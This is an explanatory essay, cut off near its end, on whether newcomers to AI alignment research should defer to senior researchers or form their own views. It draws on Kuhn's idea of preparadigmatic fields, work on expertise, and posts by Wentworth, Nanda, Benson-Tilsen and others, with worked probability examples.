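# Should newcomers to AI alignment defer to senior researchers? The argument from a field without a paradigm

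## What "preparadigmatic" and "deferring" mean in this debate

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems, including ones more powerful than today's, do what people want. Researchers in the field disagree about which problems matter most and what a solution would look like. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide posted on the online forum LessWrong, John Wentworth (2021) argues that the field therefore needs people who have their own understanding of it and are not committed to its senior researchers' strategies. Others reply that newcomers do better to rely on the judgement of people who have worked on the problem longer, especially by learning from a mentor.

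Much of the argument depends on Wentworth's description of alignment as "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers have no agreed way to frame their problems and must find one as part of the job. The word comes from a theory of how sciences mature, and that theory also bears on how far an outsider can trust a field's experts.

### Kuhn's account of a field without a paradigm

The theory comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In his usage, a paradigm starts with an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Newton's *Opticks* was one such achievement. Researchers trained on the same achievement share its problems, methods and standards, and seldom argue about fundamentals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas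 Kuhn* explains, they draw new puzzles and ways of approaching them from this model, and judge proposed solutions against it.

Before a field has such a model, it has competing schools. The book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, illustrates this with the study of light. From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of light was generally accepted. One group thought light was particles given off by objects, another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third explained it by something the eye sends out. Each school focused on the observations its theory explained best, and made special adjustments for the rest or left them for later. With no shared beliefs to build on, every writer on optics had to start from the foundations and could choose almost freely which experiments to discuss. In their books, these writers argued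 with other schools as much as they studied nature. Kuhn insists that they were scientists and that Newton drew on their findings, but he judges the net result of their work "something less than science".

Wentworth quotes the central part of this passage and says that it "very much applies to alignment research". He also takes from it the warning that researchers in such a field must spend a great deal of effort explaining why they chose their problem and tools, because readers will not share the assumptions behind the choice.

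Kuhn's other main example, electricity in the early eighteenth century, shows how the schools come to an end. Some experimenters treated attraction as fundamental and put off studying conduction. Others considered repulsion equally fundamental. Still others thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and they had trouble explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion. Several of them tried to bottle the fluid, which led them to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found it. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, and this did more than anything else to get the field to adopt his theory, although it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

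This episode complicates any attempt to cite Kuhn in favour of independent thinking, because the breakthrough came from people who shared a partial theory and worked hard to develop it. An electrician in the 1740s could join a school and contribute without starting from nothing, but the profession as a whole could not tell him which school to join.

A paradigm also changes how newcomers are trained. Once a field's foundations are settled, textbooks explain them, and researchers write short articles for colleagues who already know the basics. Kuhn observes that physics students rely mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work and have little reason to read Newton or Einstein in the original. Students of philosophy or the social sciences, by contrast, encounter competing solutions throughout their training, which each student "must ultimately evaluate for himself".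 This is the part of the book closest to the present dispute, though Kuhn is describing the students' situation and doesn't advise them whom to believe. He does remark that people who propose new paradigms are usually young or new to the field, but he is writing there about mature sciences in crisis, and he also notes that most proposals for new theories turn out to be wrong.

Kuhn revised this scheme in a 1969 postscript. He now said that the early schools also have paradigms, in the sense that the members of each school share theories, methods and examples. When a field matures, its kind of paradigm changes. A mature field has one that picks out good puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a really clever practitioner will succeed. On this version, alignment can be preparadigmatic and still contain several groups whose members agree on a good deal. A newcomer who joins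 one of these groups will find teachers and standards there, but other groups may not share those standards.

### How an outsider can tell who is an expert

Kuhn thinks the profession can be the only judge of its members' work in a mature science because shared training gives them a common basis for judgement. A patient who trusts a biochemist's account of an enzyme is relying on many other biochemists, any of whom could have caught a mistake. In a field with competing schools, a senior researcher's reputation may rest largely on the approval of people who already accept the same assumptions. Long experience still counts for something in such a field, since the veteran has at least seen more approaches fail, but it is hard for an outsider to tell how much.

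Deferring to experts makes more sense in fields where they can find out that they are wrong. Algebraic geometers, who study the shapes that polynomial equations define, can check each step of one another's proofs. A moral philosopher, however, can defend a mistaken theory for a whole career without anything exposing the mistake. A layperson who disagrees with most algebraic geometers about their subject is therefore almost certainly wrong, while one who disagrees with most moral philosophers has a much better chance of being right.

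The psychology of expertise supports the general point. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition served them well. In their 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that the quality of an expert's intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. Klein's fire commanders, who had more than a decade of experience with real and simulated fires, could usually choose a workable plan without comparing options. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army early in his career, he felt sure he could predict how each would do, even after the training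 school's statistics had shown his assessments to be nearly worthless.

So confidence is a poor guide, and years of experience are an incomplete one. Kahneman and Klein add that researchers in Klein's tradition most often identify experts by asking the experts' peers. This works only if the peers agree and there is evidence that their agreement tracks some objective measure of success. A field split into rival schools has trouble meeting either requirement.

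The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, considers the same difficulty for the person seeking advice. Laypeople can judge some fields by their results, such as whether a car starts again or planes stay up. They can't judge the results of particle physics, but they have reason to trust them because engineers rely on them to build reactors that visibly work. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has neither a test that outsiders can understand nor a link to another field that has one. Morality is one of his most likely examples. Recognising expertise on an island requires expertise, so a beginner with poor judgement will tend to pick advisers who share the fault and make it worse. Nguyen thinks expert advice can still help people with fairly good judgement improve it, but will not rescue those whose judgement is bad.

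Nguyen was not writing about alignment, which seems to be only partly an island. Other researchers can check a reported effect by rerunning the experiment on a present-day AI model, but nobody can yet check whether a line of research made a much more capable system safe. So the same senior researcher may deserve a lot of trust on one question and fairly little on another.

### Inside views and deference

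In this debate, an inside view is a person's own model and argument for a conclusion, which doesn't rely on someone else's say-so. A person with an inside view that AI is dangerous can argue for that conclusion from premises they find reasonable, and can point to the premise they would have to give up to change their mind. Another person may be just as convinced because several people they respect are.

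Forecasters use "inside view" and "outside view" in a different sense. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, a book on the habits of accurate forecasters, in which the task is to guess whether a particular family owns a pet. A good forecaster starts with the outside view, the share of American households that own a pet (about 62 per cent), and only then looks at the inside view, the details of the family. In an example from the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a team estimating how long a new curriculum will take to design can study the curriculum and its designers (inside) or look up how long past teams took (outside).

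Advice in the two vocabularies only seems to conflict. "Start with the outside view" means starting from base rates, while "form an inside view" means thinking for oneself, which a person can do using base rates. Even the forecasting term has drifted in meaning. *Taboo "Outside View"* reports that when people who say "on the outside view" are pressed, they sometimes produce a dataset of comparable cases and sometimes only a feeling that the claim is weird.

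To defer is to adopt another person's view instead of keeping or forming one's own. Rice, in *Epistemic deference*, distinguishes this from epistemic modesty, which is moving one's beliefs towards those of other people who are well placed to judge. A modest person averages many opinions, perhaps giving experts more weight, while a deferential person may follow a single adviser, which is not modest if the adviser holds an unusual view. Many newcomers to a research group follow their mentor in this way.

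*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) makes the fullest case for modesty. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have heard all of each other's arguments. Adam puts the probability that a certain tree is an oak at 0.8, and Beatrice puts it at 0.4. A bystander who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either, so he should take the midpoint, 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since the fact that a view is his own gives Adam no special reason to think that Beatrice is the one in error. Adam's view by his own lights is still 0.8, but his all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to other people's opinions, is 0.6.

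Adam should usually act on the 0.6 and tell other people the 0.8. If individual guesses scatter around the truth with a typical error of σ, and the errors are independent, the average of *n* guesses has a typical error of σ/√*n*, which is about three times smaller with ten people and ten times smaller with a hundred. But if nine of the ten have copied the tenth, the average is no better than one guess. This is called an information cascade, in which each person adopts an opinion because others hold it and a little evidence comes to look like a lot. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends one's own-lights view as the more helpful number to make public. Reporting it keeps the guesses separate so that others can combine them.

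Lewis advises believing the experts where they agree and having little confidence in any answer where they don't. On this view, a few months of private study don't justify taking sides, because to an onlooker the student is just one more person, less expert than the rest, who has joined a camp. This is a serious objection to any beginner who feels sure which alignment researchers are right, but a beginner who accepts it still has to decide what to do next.

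People also defer for reasons unrelated to who is more likely to be right. A junior researcher may run an experiment her team leader's way because she thinks the leader knows better, or because the team has agreed that the leader decides. In the second case, she can still think another way would be better, and say so. This deference to authority lets a large group carry out one plan without first persuading every member. But people can lose track of which kind of deference they are practicing. Because team leaders often do know more, someone may come to believe an assumption they adopted for the sake of the project without ever examining it. Wentworth's readers, who would be self-employed and set their own agendas, have no boss, so for them the question is almost always who knows better.

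### Three things a newcomer might defer on

"Should newcomers defer?" combines at least three questions. Suppose someone new to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has just started working under an experienced mentor.

The newcomer might defer on whether a claim is true, for example that interpretability will one day reveal when an AI system is deceiving its users. Lewis's rule fits here because belief comes in degrees, so the newcomer can give the claim a 30 per cent probability. As partial checks, Rice suggests going through a random portion of an expert's argument thoroughly or looking at how the expert's bets and predictions have turned out.

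The newcomer might defer on which problem to work on. This choice depends on many claims, the newcomer's own skills, and what other people are already doing. It does not come in degrees as credence does, because someone who gives five rival research programmes equal credence still has to work on one at a time. Feedback is slow, and feedback on whether the work reduced the danger from future systems may not arrive until those systems exist.

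Or the newcomer might defer on daily research decisions, such as which experiment to run first, whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and when to drop an idea. Researchers often learn within days whether they made the right call. If Kahneman and Klein are right about what makes intuition trustworthy, an experienced researcher's instincts should be most reliable on these decisions.

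A newcomer can defer in one of these ways but not another. The newcomer may doubt the mentor's claim about deception, join the project anyway to learn, and follow the mentor closely on experimental design. The kinds of deference also overlap, most of all in what researchers call research taste, which is the ability, mostly learned by practice, to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Taste covers both the choice of project and the small choices within it. A mentor whose experiments reliably work has shown good taste in the small choices, but that record is much weaker evidence about whether the project was the right one to start.

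## The case for forming your own view

Wentworth's argument is about which problems to work on. As premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody yet knows the right way to frame the problems of alignment.
2. The frames that researchers use now are probably not good enough.
3. Finding better ones is therefore a central part of the job.
4. People committed to the strategies of senior researchers and existing organisations are badly placed to find them.
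5. So the field needs people who have their own high-level understanding of it and choose their problems from there.

Wentworth asserts the fourth premise more than he argues for it, and the Leyden jar counts against it, because its inventors were loyal to a school. The conclusion is about the field as a whole, which can need explorers without needing every beginner to be one. And a beginner isn't likely to find a good frame just because senior researchers lack one.

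Wentworth acknowledges this last difficulty in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, quoting alignment researcher Adam Shimi's remark that most people who set out in a direction nobody has tried end up in the most obvious one, which everybody has tried. He recommends using knowledge that others in the field lack. He drew his own ideas about agency from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He warns that somebody has probably already had any idea that takes only programming skill and a little machine learning. By this reasoning, independence most benefits people who bring unusual knowledge to the field.

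The guide is for would-be independent researchers with roughly graduate-level technical skills, though not necessarily a doctorate. Wentworth tells them to read a lot of other people's work, both to learn which strategies have already failed and to pick up enough jargon to explain their own. He notes that some people enter the field through mentorship or a job at an alignment organisation, but he does not cover those routes, and he does not advise undergraduates to turn down a mentor.

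Wentworth does demand that newcomers have a model of the problem. The most common mistake he sees in them is having no idea what the main obstacles are or how their work would address them. Their model need not match his. In the comments on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he describes comparing views with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who assessed grant applications. The two expected to rank applications very differently but to agree on which ones deserved any money. Funds were plentiful at the time, and each would have backed work based on a view he thought was probably wrong, provided the view was plausible and the work would be valuable if that view were true.

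### Trial and error without a model

Wentworth's *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023) gives a reason to want a model, even a wrong one. He contrasts the median person in machine learning with Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning. Bengio co-wrote a paper on a network design that stops training signals from exploding or fading away as they pass through many steps. Wentworth thinks people don't easily stumble on such a design without first identifying that problem. He thinks the median practitioner adjusts whatever settings are available and keeps what works.

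He compares the two to people in a dark room. One remembers each spot where they bumped into something, but keeps hitting the same wall in new places. The other feels the surface, guesses that it is a wall, and plans around it. The second person learns more from each bump, even if they are sometimes wrong about where the wall runs.

Wentworth's example in the comments is a failing training run. One person suspects that the error rises much more steeply in some directions than in others, so each step overshoots and bounces back. That person can estimate the steepness, switch to a training method that handles such differences, or check whether the steps go back and forth, and expects all three tests to agree. If they don't, several other beliefs about the network come into question. Someone who suspects only that the run is stuck in a bad spot can do little except restart from a different point.

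Some fields can progress without people who have a model of why their methods work. Wentworth's grandfather did well for years as an estate agent without knowing why clients chose him. Many had met him through town events and local politics, and business fell off after he withdrew from these. Until then, steady sales had been enough to keep him doing the right thing. A crowd of people trying things at random can make most of a field's progress if there are plenty of easy discoveries left and people can tell when they have made one. Wentworth thinks this is much less likely if either condition fails.

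One commenter gave a counterexample from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Two well-known methods, TRPO and PPO, stop the system from changing too much in one step. PPO works better in practice, although TRPO has the better mathematical justification, so the commenter wondered whether researchers should simply get very fast at running experiments. Wentworth replied that he was talking about diagnosing the problem. He argued that someone first had to work out that the steps were too large, and that a person fiddling with settings would probably have invented neither method.

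The 2023 post is about fields in general, so it applies to alignment only if alignment researchers get poor feedback or have few easy discoveries left. Neither seems true of work on today's models. Another commenter pointed out that training models on human ratings of their answers had arguably achieved more than years of principled theory about ideal agents.

The question is still open for much more capable systems. Researchers were arguing about it in 2026 in the comments on *PSA*, a LessWrong post claiming that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. One researcher replied that many lessons from aligning current models, such as how to supervise them and how honesty carries over to new situations, will probably still matter as systems grow more powerful. Another objected that real experiments on aligning a superintelligence require building "the thing that kills us".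 A third said that nearly every science since the eighteenth century had grown by trial and error "informed by a narrow understanding". This seems close to what Wentworth wants, since a narrow understanding is still a model.

*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, a post that draws on conversations with about 75 fellows on AI safety and governance programmes, argues that researchers who can't explain why alignment is hard can't tell whether their project matters. A chemist can do useful work without asking why chemistry matters, but alignment researchers get terrible feedback on their work, and their field hasn't settled its basic questions. The post concedes that many researchers develop their best intuitions by doing research rather than beforehand.

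Poor feedback is also a problem for Wentworth's argument, because people correct a wrong model by noticing when it fails. In the dark room, someone who is mistaken about a wall eventually walks into it. A researcher with a mistaken theory of how superintelligent systems will behave may see no evidence against it for years, and a well-articulated theory can make that person more confident but no more accurate. The case for having one's own model is therefore strongest for questions that present-day systems can partly answer. For other questions, the model still helps a researcher decide what to look for, but it deserves much less trust.

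### Whether researchers "stack"

Newcomers who form their own views may all work in different directions. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) observed that skilled alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that quadrupling their number doesn't cut the time needed to anywhere near a quarter. He said each new person with real vision starts in a new direction. The research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, don't help each other, and Wentworth's arrival didn't speed up either one much. Soares guesses that good support might make one such researcher about twice as fast.

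Soares thinks this is healthy and typical of how fields begin, but it worries him. If every visionary's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years of study, the solution would still arrive 30 years after the first visionary started, no matter how many more joined.

A commenter questioned the fixed 30 years. If each approach takes 30 years on average and independently has the same chance of succeeding every year, the first of *n* approaches succeeds after an average of 30/*n* years. Ten people working separately would then expect a solution in three years, the same as if their work had stacked perfectly. But this assumes that a breakthrough can come on the first day. If every approach needs 20 years of groundwork and then takes another 10 on average, the expected wait is 20 + 10/*n* years, or 21 years for ten people. So the value of working separately depends on how much of the work has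 to be done in sequence.

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares suggests that many people can observe the behaviour of current systems in parallel, while work that needs new concepts has to be done in sequence and might even have to wait for a generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory.

Other commenters thought that failed approaches help too, because they map the problem and let the next person start closer to a solution. In the most critical reply, a commenter blamed the culture, saying that academic journals force authors to build on earlier work, while LessWrong rewards people for reinventing ideas in their own terms, which is more fun. If so, some of the scattering that looks like exploration is wasted effort. Soares's observation that researchers don't stack can't settle the matter, because it would hold whether the scattering was useful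 or wasteful.

In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), Ryan Kidd argues for pursuing more agendas at once, chosen so that they won't all fail for the same reason, partly because the field lacks a paradigm. Kidd was then co-director of MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. A newcomer who joins a neglected agenda and follows its leader closely also adds to the field's variety, perhaps more than one who thinks independently and arrives at the most popular idea.

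### What borrowed opinions do to a person and a group

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the hard technical problems of alignment, lists the costs of borrowing opinions. He argues that a borrowed opinion comes without the detail behind it, so the borrower can't act on it well or revise it correctly when new evidence arrives. He accepts that deferring often makes sense anyway, since other people know more about most things.

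A commenter on *The obvious reason to form inside views is to form truer beliefs* gives the example of two researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice has thought hard about alignment and reached a view that "robustness" describes better than any other single word, though not fully. Bob starts a project based on the word. He probably makes some system more robust, but in a different way from the one Alice had in mind, and the result is useless for alignment. The commenter advises Bob to first work out how solving robustness would reduce the danger from AI. He can let Alice choose what he thinks about and still form his own beliefs. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* similarly recommends deferring on what is worth investigating, then using one's own judgement throughout the investigation.

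Benson-Tilsen adds that people who plan to defer have little reason to look for information, so less of it reaches the group. They may also copy beliefs that nobody holds. If a respected researcher publishes on chatbots mainly because funders like the topic, a follower may conclude that the researcher considers chatbots the central part of the problem. Deference reinforces itself when people choose whom to follow by counting existing followers.

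A numerical example illustrates two of his other mechanisms, repeated counting and correlated errors. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and three people each have an independent signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. If all three agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so an observer should be about 93 per cent confident. Now suppose the second and third people ignored their own signals and copied the first. An observer who thinks the three answers are independent will still be 93 per cent confident, when only 70 per cent is warranted. With ten people, nine of them copying, the observer's confidence passes 99.9 per cent, still based on one signal.

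Copying does harm by leading an observer to count one signal repeatedly. It would also make the three people's errors coincide, even if the observer knew about the copying. When the three judge independently, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them is right. When two copy the first, the chance falls to 70 per cent, because all three are wrong whenever the first is.

However, newcomers' signals are usually worse than an expert's. Suppose the first person is an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time and the other two are beginners who are right 55 per cent of the time. If all three judge for themselves and take a majority vote, they are right only about 65 per cent of the time, so they would do better to follow the expert. But the chance that at least one of them is right is still about 94 per cent. The beginners should therefore defer when deciding what to believe, but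 not when the aim is for somebody in the field to be on the right track. Wentworth's argument concerns the second aim, and these figures support it only if the field can eventually recognise which of the three was right.

### Deferring to Yudkowsky

In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Benson-Tilsen offers his own career as an example of correlated error. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. When people asked why, he gave reasons that led from decision theory to the kinds of agent that are possible, and from there to ways of setting an AI's values. He still thinks those reasons are true and useful, but he now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky had been working on it, it seemed interesting, and he knew some mathematics.

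Benson-Tilsen considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, but believes that following him led a group of people to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build such systems. Because each of them could recite reasons, a listener would have mistaken their agreement for many separate judgements.

Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor who has worked on decision theory, objected in the comments that nobody needed to defer to Yudkowsky on strategy. He listed what he regards as Yudkowsky's mistakes, including planning to build safe AI first without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race, believing that a small team could win such a race, and expecting faster progress on decision theory, which remains unsolved some sixteen years later. Dai says these mistakes seemed obvious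 to him at the time and that he argued against them in writing. He grants that people can't become expert in everything from tariffs to vaccines, but says those who meant to spend their careers on AI risk could have become expert in its strategy first.

Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions is difficult enough to fill a career, and that he couldn't have mastered them as "a kid starting to think" about how to help. He also said that Dai had mistaken his position. He had told dozens of newcomers between 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer, and he had picked Yudkowsky as his example because deferring did harm even when people deferred to the best person available. His post was about limiting the damage from the deference that will happen anyway.

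Dai conceded part of the misunderstanding, but he still wanted to know why so many capable people hadn't formed their own judgement. His challenge applies more strongly to researchers with years in the field than to those in their first months. Dai's own early disagreement shows that it was possible, although he had thought about these matters for a long time and wasn't a typical newcomer. He also suggested that Yudkowsky was better at explaining the background to strategic questions than at choosing strategies, and that people had trusted his strategies because he explained the background well. A beginner could check for that mistake without mastering either subject.

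In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), his fullest advice, Benson-Tilsen assumes that newcomers already defer on many important questions, which he calls normal and necessary. He advises them to find out where they defer, then gradually begin to doubt and investigate. He tells them to study what others have learned "but defer as little as possible", and to take the most care over background assumptions that determine what they investigate, because such assumptions often steer people into years of work. He also warns that people often ask questions like "alignment to what?", which he considers fair, to avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to teach them.

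For practice, he recommends inventing complete proposals for safe AI and working out why each must fail, five or ten times as often as one otherwise would. He suggests a short reading list, mostly by Yudkowsky, and not much reading beyond it. This list is in tension with his own story, since independent thinkers who all start from one author may share that author's blind spots.

Benson-Tilsen says that his advice is not the consensus and that he offers no evidence for it. The advice is for people working on the hardest technical problems, though he doesn't especially think anyone should work on them, because he considers stopping the development of more capable AI more important. He has suggested to about ten people that they take a job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. He doesn't know whether this has worked for anyone, except perhaps for some who ended up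 at MIRI, himself included. He guesses that most people who try it adopt the opinions of their workplace.

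## The case for deferring and for learning from a mentor

Neel Nanda, who went on to run an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, nearly gave up on AI safety because people kept telling him to think for himself. He recalled in 2022 that he took this to mean he had to work out, before he graduated, whether AI was dangerous and which research direction was best. Working on something because clever people recommended it seemed shameful to him. But those people disagreed with one another, so he was expecting himself to solve a problem that most of them must be getting wrong. He could have gone into quantitative finance instead, a safe path he knew he would enjoy.

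Nanda took a year out, did three internships in a row, and asked every researcher he met how their work was supposed to help. One, at OpenAI, said he too had started without clear views and had formed them on the job. Nanda then joined the AI company Anthropic to work on interpretability under Chris Olah, though he wasn't sure this was the best option. Over the following months he began to form his own views, but he still deferred to others on many questions.

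He concluded that people can act without an inside view. A doctorate takes years to give someone an inside view of one narrow topic, and he thinks whether AI threatens humanity is a harder question than most thesis topics. He suggests spending about a tenth of one's time on such questions in the long run, and more when a big career decision is due.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, had a different experience. He says he formed his views by shutting himself away for months to think about safety, while reading and talking to other graduate students. He thinks people who work on a topic come to understand that topic, but don't necessarily understand the overall danger better, because nobody can experiment on an AI that doesn't exist yet. Someone who studies how AI learns from human feedback, for example, will learn the problems with human feedback. If Shah is right, learning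 on the job does little to help answer Wentworth's question of which problems the field should work on.

### What an inside view is for

Nanda considers four reasons to form an inside view: having true beliefs, keeping the community's thinking healthy, staying motivated and doing good research.

He is least convinced by the first. He says he can easily find people who are cleverer than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and he can believe them. He predicts that a newcomer could beat the vast majority of inside views on alignment by taking a majority vote of five respected researchers, or by adopting all the beliefs of one of the five, chosen at random. Inside views feel true to the people who hold them, but that feeling can't be strong evidence, because many of these views contradict one another.

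Lewis makes the general version of this argument in his case for modesty. He says that people who bet against expert opinion assume that experts are fairly often so bad at finding the truth that a sensible outsider could do better, and that the outsider can reliably tell when. Anyone who doubts either claim should defer. Lewis looked for a track record among the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, and in 2017 he credited them with one big win, on AI, and little else.

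That win is awkward for the case for deference, since the people who first worried about AI risk were not following the AI profession of their day. Lewis also accepts that it may be worth believing the experts while working as if one's own impression were right, because one might discover something important. A researcher who did this would be doing most of what Wentworth asks.

Nanda accepts the second reason, the health of the community, but wouldn't spend more than 5 per cent of his effort on it. He tries to keep the beliefs he reaches through his own reasoning separate from those he holds after taking other people's views into account, so that he doesn't contribute to information cascades.

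A simulation described in the comments on Lewis's essay suggests that deferring can make a group much less accurate even when it helps each member. People guess a cow's weight in turn, and each announces a blend of the average guess so far and their own independent estimate. Individuals do best when the average makes up about 78 per cent of the blend, but the group then learns slowly. The average of the first hundred guesses has a typical error about 0.4 times that of one person's unaided estimate, compared with 0.1 times if everyone had announced only their own estimate.

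Nanda's habit of separating the two beliefs solves this problem for opinions but not for careers, because a newcomer who joins a popular research programme makes it more popular, whatever reasons she gives.

Motivation matters most to Nanda, because he finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. He treats this as a fact about his own psychology. He thinks people who feel differently can do good work as engineers or research assistants by following the advice of someone they trust.

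The fourth reason, research quality, leads to the argument for mentors. Researchers need to understand what is going on in their subject to make the many small decisions they face each day. Nanda points out that this is just as true in pure mathematics, so someone can understand their subject very well and do good research without making AI any safer.

### Borrowing a mentor's taste

Nanda thinks a mentor's job is to lend the newcomer such a picture. The newcomer uses it to make decisions, the mentor corrects them, and over time the newcomer absorbs the mentor's way of thinking and adds to it. One of Nanda's top priorities at Anthropic was to absorb as many of Olah's ideas as he could.

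Mentoring partly answers the complaint that people who defer adopt opinions without the detail behind them. Shah gave some illustrative numbers for his example of Alice and Bob. If Bob starts a project on robustness because Alice named it, he might have a 1 per cent chance of making valuable progress. If he works on a less important topic that he understands, he might have a 50 per cent chance. Robustness would have to be more than fifty times as valuable to be the better choice. But Shah added that if Alice is available to mentor Bob, carrying out her research programme would probably do more good than either option. She could explain her reasons in regular meetings as he needed them.

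Nanda gets at those reasons mainly by paraphrasing. He asks a researcher why, concretely, their work reduces the danger from AI, or why they aren't working on something else. Then he repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he has got wrong or left out. Correcting a summary is easier for the researcher than teaching from nothing. Nanda also finds it awkward to say confused things aloud, so he notices where he doesn't understand or is just taking someone's word. After doing this with several people, he can see where their models differ. He also asks what would change the researcher's mind about what to work on. Some researchers chose their topic because it suits them or is fun, rather than because they think it is the most important, and a newcomer shouldn't defer to them about importance.

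Nanda advises people to understand a view before judging it. Shah doubted that understanding and judging can be separated so neatly. He had trouble imagining someone who understood another person's view well enough to predict how it would change with new evidence, yet couldn't evaluate it. If he's right, a newcomer who carefully paraphrases other people's views will end up with opinions of her own.

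By 2025 Nanda was mostly the mentor in these conversations, having supervised more than twenty papers by the time he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process*. In *My research process*, a later post in the same series, he compares learning taste to training a neural network, which starts out with poor guesses and needs a lot of good data. A researcher working alone gets that data slowly, by trying things and seeing what happens, but a mentor can supply the right answer, or at least a better one, straight away. Nanda tells newcomers to predict what their mentor will say before asking, and to find out why whenever they are wrong. They can also guess the methods and results of published papers before reading on, although journals favour positive results and many papers are flawed.

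People learn faster when they find out sooner whether they were right. According to *My research process*, researchers get this feedback within minutes to days when designing an experiment, fixing code or reading a graph, but only after months or even years when choosing a research problem. Nanda therefore thinks it normal for people early in their careers to rely heavily on mentors or established research directions for the big choices while they practise the small ones. He also warns that researchers usually become confident in their ideas well before those ideas are any good.

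Nanda calls the field pre-paradigmatic, and he thinks the lack of a standard method to memorise makes deep conceptual understanding more important. A mentor is, in his view, the quickest source of that understanding. Wentworth draws a different lesson from much the same premise. Nanda is also warier than Wentworth of what people bring from other fields, because he finds that taste often transfers poorly or comes with bad habits. Both could be right, since a biologist may have a useful idea about agency but poor instincts about experiments on neural networks.

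A mentor's taste in problems also comes from slow feedback. Nanda used to be excited about reverse-engineering neural networks completely. By September 2025 he thought that goal was basically doomed and preferred partial understanding that people can use. He also described a run of papers that made small improvements to sparse autoencoders as a fad, though he had worked on some of them. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for breaking a network's activity into parts that people can interpret. A student who had absorbed his earlier taste would have learned how to run and check experiments, which is still useful, but would also have adopted a view of the field's direction that he has since abandoned.

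### Ten researchers with ten views

Nanda uses an example to argue that following one mentor closely can be sensible, even though it means neglecting the others. Suppose ten good alignment researchers all believe different things, and only one is right. A newcomer who can't tell which one should give each view a 10 per cent chance. Nanda argues that the newcomer will still do much better, on average, by picking one researcher at random, fully adopting that person's views and working on that person's agenda.

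Whether this follows depends on how the value of research grows with the time spent on it. Let *v*(*t*) be the value of spending a fraction *t* of a career on the correct agenda. If the newcomer commits to one agenda at random, she has a one-in-ten chance of producing *v*(1), so her expected value is *v*(1)/10. If she divides her time equally among all ten, she is certain to produce *v*(1/10).

If value is proportional to time, committing and splitting both give 0.1. If value grows with the square of time, committing still gives 0.1 but splitting gives only 0.01. If value grows with the square root of time, splitting gives about 0.32, roughly three times as much as committing. Nanda's conclusion therefore holds only if concentrated work has increasing returns.

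Research often has such returns, at least at first. If every agenda takes a year to learn and a career lasts ten years, someone who splits her time among ten agendas spends all of it learning, while someone who commits to one gets nine productive years, with a one-in-ten chance that they count. Taste also improves with practice. But the easiest discoveries in a neglected agenda may come in the first few months, and a quick experiment may be enough to show that another agenda is hopeless.

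A newcomer can also try several agendas before committing to one. Nanda tried theoretical work, work on fairness and bias, and interpretability before settling on interpretability. If short trials give any evidence about which agenda is promising, or which suits her, she can do better this way than by picking at random.

The example changes again when many newcomers follow the same advice. If ten of them each choose an agenda at random, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one picks the right one. If all ten join the most famous researcher, and fame doesn't predict who is right, the chance is 10 per cent. On average, one newcomer works on the right agenda in both cases, so losing variety matters only if the first person on that agenda contributes more than the tenth. But fame may help predict who is right. If the famous researcher has a 30 per cent chance of being right, three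 newcomers on average will work on the right agenda, but there is still a 70 per cent chance that none will.

Nanda's own recommendation avoids the worst of this. He thinks almost every safety researcher with an idea for an agenda should get funding and enough people to carry it out, even if he considers the idea worthless. In his view, newcomers can help by joining whichever agenda suits them best. He also advises people looking for a mentor to approach researchers who have time for them rather than the most prominent ones.

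### Choosing whom to trust

Nanda's plan of believing people who know more requires the newcomer to identify them. Yudkowsky is an obvious candidate, since he has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else. In 2022, after Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's forecasting record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel was especially concerned about newcomers, who may be more inclined to defer to well-known figures and less aware of how much others disagree.

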